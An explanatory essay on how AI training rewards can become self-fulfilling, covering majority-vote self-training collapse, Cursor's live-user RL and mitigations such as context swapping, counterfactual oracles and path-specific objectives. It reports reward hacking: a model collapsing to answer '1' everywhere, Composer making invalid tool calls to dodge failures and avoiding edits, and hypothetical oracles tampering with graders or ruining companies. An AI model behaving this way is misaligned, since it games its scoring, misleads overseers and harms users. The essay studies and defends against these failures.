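A model's weights carry over between episodes despite even the most thorough reset, which creates a problem if the model's own answers determine the reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied such a method, meant for problems without an answer key, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* A language model writes 32 solutions to a math problem, and each solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise.

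Every problem is a separate episode with a single step. The episode ends once the model has answered and received its reward, so there is no later reward to discount and no environment to reset. But the reward depends on how the model votes, and every update changes how it will vote next time.

The method works at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single answer is. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on competition problems outside its training data. When they trained it on either of two sets of problems, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers. When trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it improved just as quickly at first, but its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200 it gave the answer 1 to every problem, surrounded by incoherent text.

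The reward rose suddenly when the model collapsed. A model that always gives the same answer earns the highest possible reward without doing any mathematics, because its answers always agree. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

Suppose the model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, so training makes it more common, which makes the next vote on that problem more one-sided. The average reward rises from about 0.6 towards 1 while the accuracy falls from 0.4 towards 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that, in general, training on a single problem makes the probability of the most likely answer converge to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The collapse on DAPO went further because all problems share the same weights, and one habit spread to all of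 them.

The update credits an answer only for agreeing with the present vote, not for making later votes easier to match. But the same behaviour does both, so training that reinforces it for agreeing with the present vote also makes later votes easier to match. This is selected self-fulfilment within a single learner, and setting $\gamma$ to 0 can't prevent it.

Shafayat and colleagues tested this explanation by taking the majority answers once from the original model and using them as fixed labels. Training then remained stable and reached a similar level of performance. Some of these labels were also wrong, but the model could no longer influence them. This is good evidence that the damage came from the model's influence on its own labels, and not simply from wrong labels.

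The collapse also depended on the training problems. When Shafayat and colleagues used only the easiest third of DAPO, the model didn't collapse in three passes through the data. They also trained it on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, and its votes became unanimous on almost every one, but its accuracy stayed high. They suspect that the model had nothing more to learn once the votes on those 30 were unanimous. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the votes are still divided, and giving the same answer to every problem may then be the easiest way to make them agree.

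### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why this method works despite the argument about a single problem. Training adds up the updates from many problems and applies the total to shared weights. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm to its own problem, and the harm depends mostly on whether errors from different problems push the weights in the same direction.

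Wilson and colleagues measured this by computing, for the same set of answers, the update from majority votes and the update from correct labels. After they corrected for random variation between problems, the two updates pointed in the same direction in five models. In one training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

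They also deliberately corrupted correct labels. If each label flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is $(1 - 2\varepsilon)$ times the correct one, so flipping 30% of the labels shrinks it to 40% of its length without changing its direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length, the errors no longer cancelled and the update no longer pointed in the correct direction. A larger batch doesn't solve this, because the shared error grows as fast as the useful signal.

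These findings are compatible with the collapse on DAPO. A model that tends to answer 1 makes the same error on every problem, so the errors can't cancel out. Shafayat and colleagues also used only 16 problems per update, while Wilson and colleagues estimate that the useful signal begins to dominate at around 40 or 50. Small batches may have given the early errors more influence, although the models differed and errors can also cancel over successive updates.

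Wilson and colleagues describe their result as local. The updates agree at every stage they examined, but training on correct labels ends with better majority answers. They expect votes to fail where many problems share an error, or where training repeats the same problems until errors accumulate. So we can't tell from the first few hundred steps of such a run whether it is safe to continue.

Developers have since tried to make the votes more reliable. The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes one method that intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes, and another that adds a slowly changing teacher model and checks whether answers to related questions agree. The survey concludes that such methods reduce the bias but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

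### Training on live users

People who use a product every day are a persistent environment, and some developers now train on their reactions continuously. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described two such systems. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, showing a suggestion earns

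$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

on average, so the model should stay silent unless $p$ is above 25%. Cursor releases a new version and collects the data for the next update within two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from leaving out unwanted suggestions.

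That is what the designers intended, but the same reward could rise for another reason. Users who have seen many good suggestions may start to accept new ones without reading them. Accepting a suggestion out of habit earns the same 0.75 as accepting it after careful thought, and the habit remains when the next version arrives. The company's account doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. The company could check by showing the same suggestions to new users, who haven't had time to form the habit.

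Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. They also report that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, after running it through fixed tests. At that pace, the eleven retrainings in the market example would take little more than two days, although people change their habits more slowly.

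Composer also learned to hack its reward in two ways:

- The training system discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad mark. The company fixed this by counting those examples as failures.
- Composer received no penalty for code that it didn't write. It learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply until the company changed the reward.

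Both hacks exploited the scoring and didn't require Composer to change its users. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks easier to notice, because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark and each hack amounts to a bug report. If the reward truly captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model. This argument is convincing for hacks that annoy people, but less so for changes in what people want or expect, because users whose standards have slipped won't complain and the company's fixed tests don't include users.

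Two of Cursor's plans would increase the influence of one interaction on the next. The company expects agents to work for hours before a user responds, so each reward will cover a whole task instead of a single edit. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A version trained on one organisation would keep working with the same programmers and code, so whatever it did to the programmers' habits would affect its later rewards.

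No developer seems to have published a comparable account of training agents whose memory lasts from one task to the next. In such a system, both the user and the agent's notes about the user would persist between tasks. An outer loop that compared agents over several weeks could then favour those whose notes and users had adapted to each other, though some of that adaptation would be good service.

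## Ways to keep a model from profiting by changes it caused

A company that can't reset its users, and wants to keep comparing models, can still try to prevent a model from benefiting from the changes it causes. The company can pass the benefit to a different model, score only the answers that nobody acted on, or calculate the reward as if the change had not happened.

### Rotating learners between environments

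Krueger and colleagues propose passing the benefit on, in a method they call context swapping. It trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves each learner to another copy after every step. If we number both from 0 to $N-1$, learner $i$ acts at step $t$ in copy

$$j = (i + t) \bmod N.$$

At each step, every learner moves to the next copy, returning to copy 0 after the last. Learner $i$ enters the copy that learner $i+1$ has just left, so each learner always inherits the state that the same neighbour left.

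Suppose five learners play the game against the previous move, where the previous move is now whatever the last learner did in that copy. One learner always cooperates and the other four always defect. After the first round, their rewards are:

| Learner | Reward per round if each stays in its own copy | Reward per round with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| The cooperator | 0 | −1 |
| The defector that follows it | −1/2 | 1/2 |
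| Each of the other three defectors | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The total is −2 either way. Cooperating still lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next reward in that copy by 1, but the neighbour now receives the 1. The cooperator drops from the best score to the worst, so population-based training (PBT) replaces it instead of copying it.

The same holds in a large population. If a share $x$ of the learners cooperate and are spread at random, a cooperator averages $x - 1$ and a defector averages $x - 1/2$. Everyone does better when more learners cooperate, but a defector still averages 1/2 more than a cooperator.

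In both of Krueger's tests, rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. It also worked when REINFORCE replaced PBT as the outer loop. With rotation, Q-learners also never ended up mostly cooperating, because a learner's usual actions no longer predicted the state it inherited.

The method worked less well in small populations with frequent selection. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this, but luck probably contributes. A learner's own move changes its reward by 1/2, but a neighbour's move changes it by 1, so a cooperator that follows another cooperator outranks a defector that follows a defector. When PBT copies two of the ten learners after every step, a few lucky cooperators can spread before the inner loop corrects them.

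### What rotation assumes

Krueger and colleagues recommend using more learners than there are steps in the outer loop's interval, so that each learner visits a copy at most once before the outer loop acts. With 10 learners and an interval of 100 steps, each learner would visit every copy ten times and could profit from any lasting change it had made. In the game, the next learner's move erases the change, but a change in readers' tastes would still be there when the learner returned.

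The copies also must not influence one another. If one group of users passes its new tastes on to another, a learner can encounter the effects of its own actions in a copy it has never visited.

Finally, the copies have to be similar enough for one learner to do well in all of them. They weren't in the simulated news site, where the readerships drifted apart, so the best recommendation in one copy could be wrong in the next. Krueger and colleagues found that rotation mainly hampered learning without PBT and had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the drift with it.

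Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tested rotation again in a slightly modified version of the site, with 100 random seeds. Rotation slowed learning at first, so readers' interests changed less. But learning from many groups of readers eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and interests then drifted further than without rotation.

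Rotation also needs learners that differ. If a company serves everyone with the same weights, it has nothing to rotate, because every user gets the same model. Even separate learners could cooperate if they reasoned evidentially and expected the other learners to choose as they do.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) designed a training method for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. For a small, random share of questions, the method hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic grader later scores the hidden answer against the real outcome. For all the remaining questions, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends before anyone reads the answer.

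If $F$ is the quantity in question and $o$ is the oracle's answer, the reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The score $S$ has to be one that an honest expected value maximises, such as $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this design a counterfactual oracle.

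Suppose a model is asked to forecast the price of a share next month. If investors see no forecast, the price averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If they read a forecast $f$, the average becomes $70 + 0.6f$ and the standard deviation stays at 10. A forecast of 0 is an exception, because it makes lenders panic and the share becomes worthless.

| Forecast | Average price if investors read it | Squared error if investors read it | Squared error if nobody reads it |
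|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 130 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 175 | 175 | 100 | 5,725 |

An oracle scored on its published forecasts does best by forecasting 0 and ruining the company. Ordinary retraining on published forecasts would start at 100 and climb through 130 and 148 towards 175, where publishing the forecast makes it true. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 100, because its reward depends only on the last column. It therefore avoids both planned and incidental self-fulfilment here, but when investors read its forecast, the forecast is on average 30 too low.

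Armstrong and O'Rorke used the same response in a simulation with 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. If people saw the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them. Its error on those forecasts fell to zero, but it kept making errors on published forecasts, where the mean squared error should settle at about 19 under these rules.

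Real investors could also respond in the opposite way. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely an influential oracle's predictions are to be self-negating. Users can correct the forecast only if they know the direction and size of investors' response, but the oracle's training doesn't depend on either.

The method works only for questions that a machine can grade after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rorke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs, without having seen the oracle's prediction.

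### Training on a random sample of episodes

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes the same design in ordinary machine-learning terms. When an erasure occurs, the question becomes a training example. People may look at the question to produce the correct label, but the oracle's answer must not influence them. The oracle keeps learning while in use, so it can adapt as the world changes.

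Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* recommends choosing the training examples only after the system has produced its answers. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave well on training examples and differently on the rest. This guarantees the same behaviour in both cases, but the outcomes may still differ because only published answers change the world.

Choosing examples this way yields little training data. With erasures on 1% of questions, 3,000 training examples require 300,000 questions, and people go without an answer to 3,000 of them. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but make the oracle less useful. Christiano thinks the full method would be overkill in most cases, and that developers could usually find a less demanding alternative.

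Wei Dai originally wrote that reward hacking can't happen if a secure system only measures the distance between the answer and the label. A commenter objected that the grader is a physical machine, which a capable oracle might tamper with. Another replied that gradient descent wouldn't train the oracle to tamper. Wei Dai then changed position, because an oracle whose goal is accurate answers and one whose goal is a good reading from the grader behave identically until one of them has a chance to tamper, so training alone can't distinguish between them.

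A published answer can also make later questions easier, and some of those will be training examples. If a forecast of 0 ruins the company, the answer to every later question about its share price is certain. Armstrong and O'Rorke rule this out by requiring the oracle to maximise reward only in its current episode, but an outer loop that compared oracles on their erased answers over many months could favour oracles that do this.

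In the price example, trying to ruin the company risks a large error. If an erasure hides the forecast of 0, the forecast adds 10,000 to the squared error. Otherwise, it reduces the squared error by 100 on each later erased question. With erasures on 1% of questions, the strategy lowers the expected total error only if the oracle goes on to answer more than about 101 questions about that share. An outer loop would favour a way of making prices predictable much sooner if it added less error.

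### Several oracles that forecast the same price

A commenter on Wei Dai's essay pointed out that other people may have counterfactual oracles too. When one oracle's answer is hidden, people can usually still see the others' answers. The oracles can then learn from one another's influence and drift towards the self-fulfilling forecasts each was designed to avoid.

We can calculate how far this goes for two oracles that forecast the share price. Suppose each has erasures on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, independently of the other, and the price responds to the average of whatever forecasts investors see. When one oracle's forecast is hidden, the other's is public with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. If both settle on the same forecast $f$, it must satisfy

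$$f = (1-\varepsilon)(70 + 0.6f) + 100\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the solution is about 173, almost as high as the self-fulfilling forecast of 175. Hiding 10% of the answers lowers it only to about 159. Each oracle is correctly trained on answers that nobody read, but the other oracle has already moved the price.

The oracles would forecast 100 if their erasures always happened at the same time. Their owners could arrange this by sharing one source of random numbers, but competing investment firms have little reason to coordinate their erasures. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn of a similar mistake within a single organisation. If its staff respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may learn to predict what happens after they read the second oracle's answer.

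Scoring several predictors against one another can also help. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers experts who predict the outcome of each option open to a decision-maker. An expert who wants only to be accurate gains by steering the decision towards the most predictable option. Hudson shows that zero-sum competition between the experts removes this incentive, intuitively because an easier prediction task helps an expert's rivals as much as the expert. PBT also ranks its learners against one another, but this doesn't help when each learner has its own environment, because a change there benefits only the learner that made it.

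*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a counterfactual oracle that never withholds a real answer, because it erases answers only in the world model it uses for planning. The oracle therefore depends on that model correctly predicting what would happen if nobody read its answers.

### Calculating reward as if the influence had not happened

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also rely on a causal model, but they use it to remove one kind of influence from the reward and leave the others in. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately changing it. People's political beliefs are an example. Their path-specific objective is

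$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a, Z(\bar a))\,\big],$$

where $U$ is the total reward, $a$ is the action the agent is considering, and $Z(\bar a)$ is how the delicate part would have developed after some default action $\bar a$. The agent gets credit for everything else that its action brings about. In the causal diagrams used to analyse MONA, this amounts to deleting every path from the action to the delicate part, so the agent has no control incentive there.

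In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there after the push, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short path.

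Unlike myopic training, this method lets the agent plan any distance ahead. In the game against one's own previous move, designers could treat the next state as delicate. Even a learner with $\gamma = 0.99$ would then defect, because cooperating lowers its reward by 1/2 now and the calculation uses the same next state whichever action it takes. But if the game also offered a harmless action that gave up some reward now for more later, the learner could still choose it.

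The difficulty is estimating how the delicate part would have developed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways:

- Simulate what would have happened under a policy that the designers trust.
- Use a rule for how the delicate part normally changes.
- Assume that it stays as it was.

However designers make the estimate, it must not depend on the agent's action. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the quantity, because it combines outcomes that nobody can observe together. For a recommender, these are the loyalty of a reader who saw an article and the interests the same reader would have had without seeing it. In a simulation, a programmer can copy the interests from one run into another, but with real people, designers need further assumptions about cause and effect.

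### The news site with a path-specific score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried all three estimates in the simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may earn loyalty through good service. PBT then ranked the recommenders by how well they would have done if readers' interests had developed without their influence. For the version with a trusted policy, the researchers simulated readers who saw random articles.

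All three versions reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts compared with ordinary PBT, and the simulated policy did slightly better than the others. Accuracy didn't drop noticeably, and training took less than 15% longer. Since the versions changed only how PBT scored the recommenders, selection must have caused some of the original drift.

Much of the drift remained. Even random recommendations changed readers' interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more by repeating the same topics. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore say the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They consider this hard to prove. For example, if the articles that interest a reader most also radicalise them, a recommender trained only to interest the reader will choose those articles.

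### What designers must know about the influence

| Method | What designers must know | What they don't need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Context swapping | That the copies are similar and that effects stay within a copy | Which part of the environment the learner changes |
| Scoring unread answers | Every way in which the answer, or another oracle's answer, could reach the outcome | How people respond to the answer |
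| Path-specific objectives | Which part of the world is delicate, how it would otherwise have developed, and how it affects the reward | Which state of the delicate part would be best |

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard context swapping as a restricted form of their own method, in which the other copies represent the world without the learner's influence. They think swapping only weakens the incentive, because the copies represent that world poorly when they drift apart, and the learner eventually returns to the copy it changed. Decoupled approval also fits their scheme, with the rating system as the delicate part.

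A detailed causal model lets designers choose which changes a system may profit from, but they can choose wrongly. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt didn't treat loyalty as delicate, so their recommenders could still benefit when some types of reader visited less often and the readership became easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues count this as cheating. Designers have to decide whether such a change is good service or manipulation before they can write the objective. They don't have to decide this with context swapping, because rotation passes on the benefits of the change in either case.

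An assistant that remembers its users doesn't suit any of these methods well. Rotation would give users a different model in every conversation, and users can't rate a reply they never read. A path-specific objective would require estimating what each user would have wanted without the assistant's influence. As a rough substitute, people who have never used the assistant could rate a sample of its replies, but they would know less about what the user needs.
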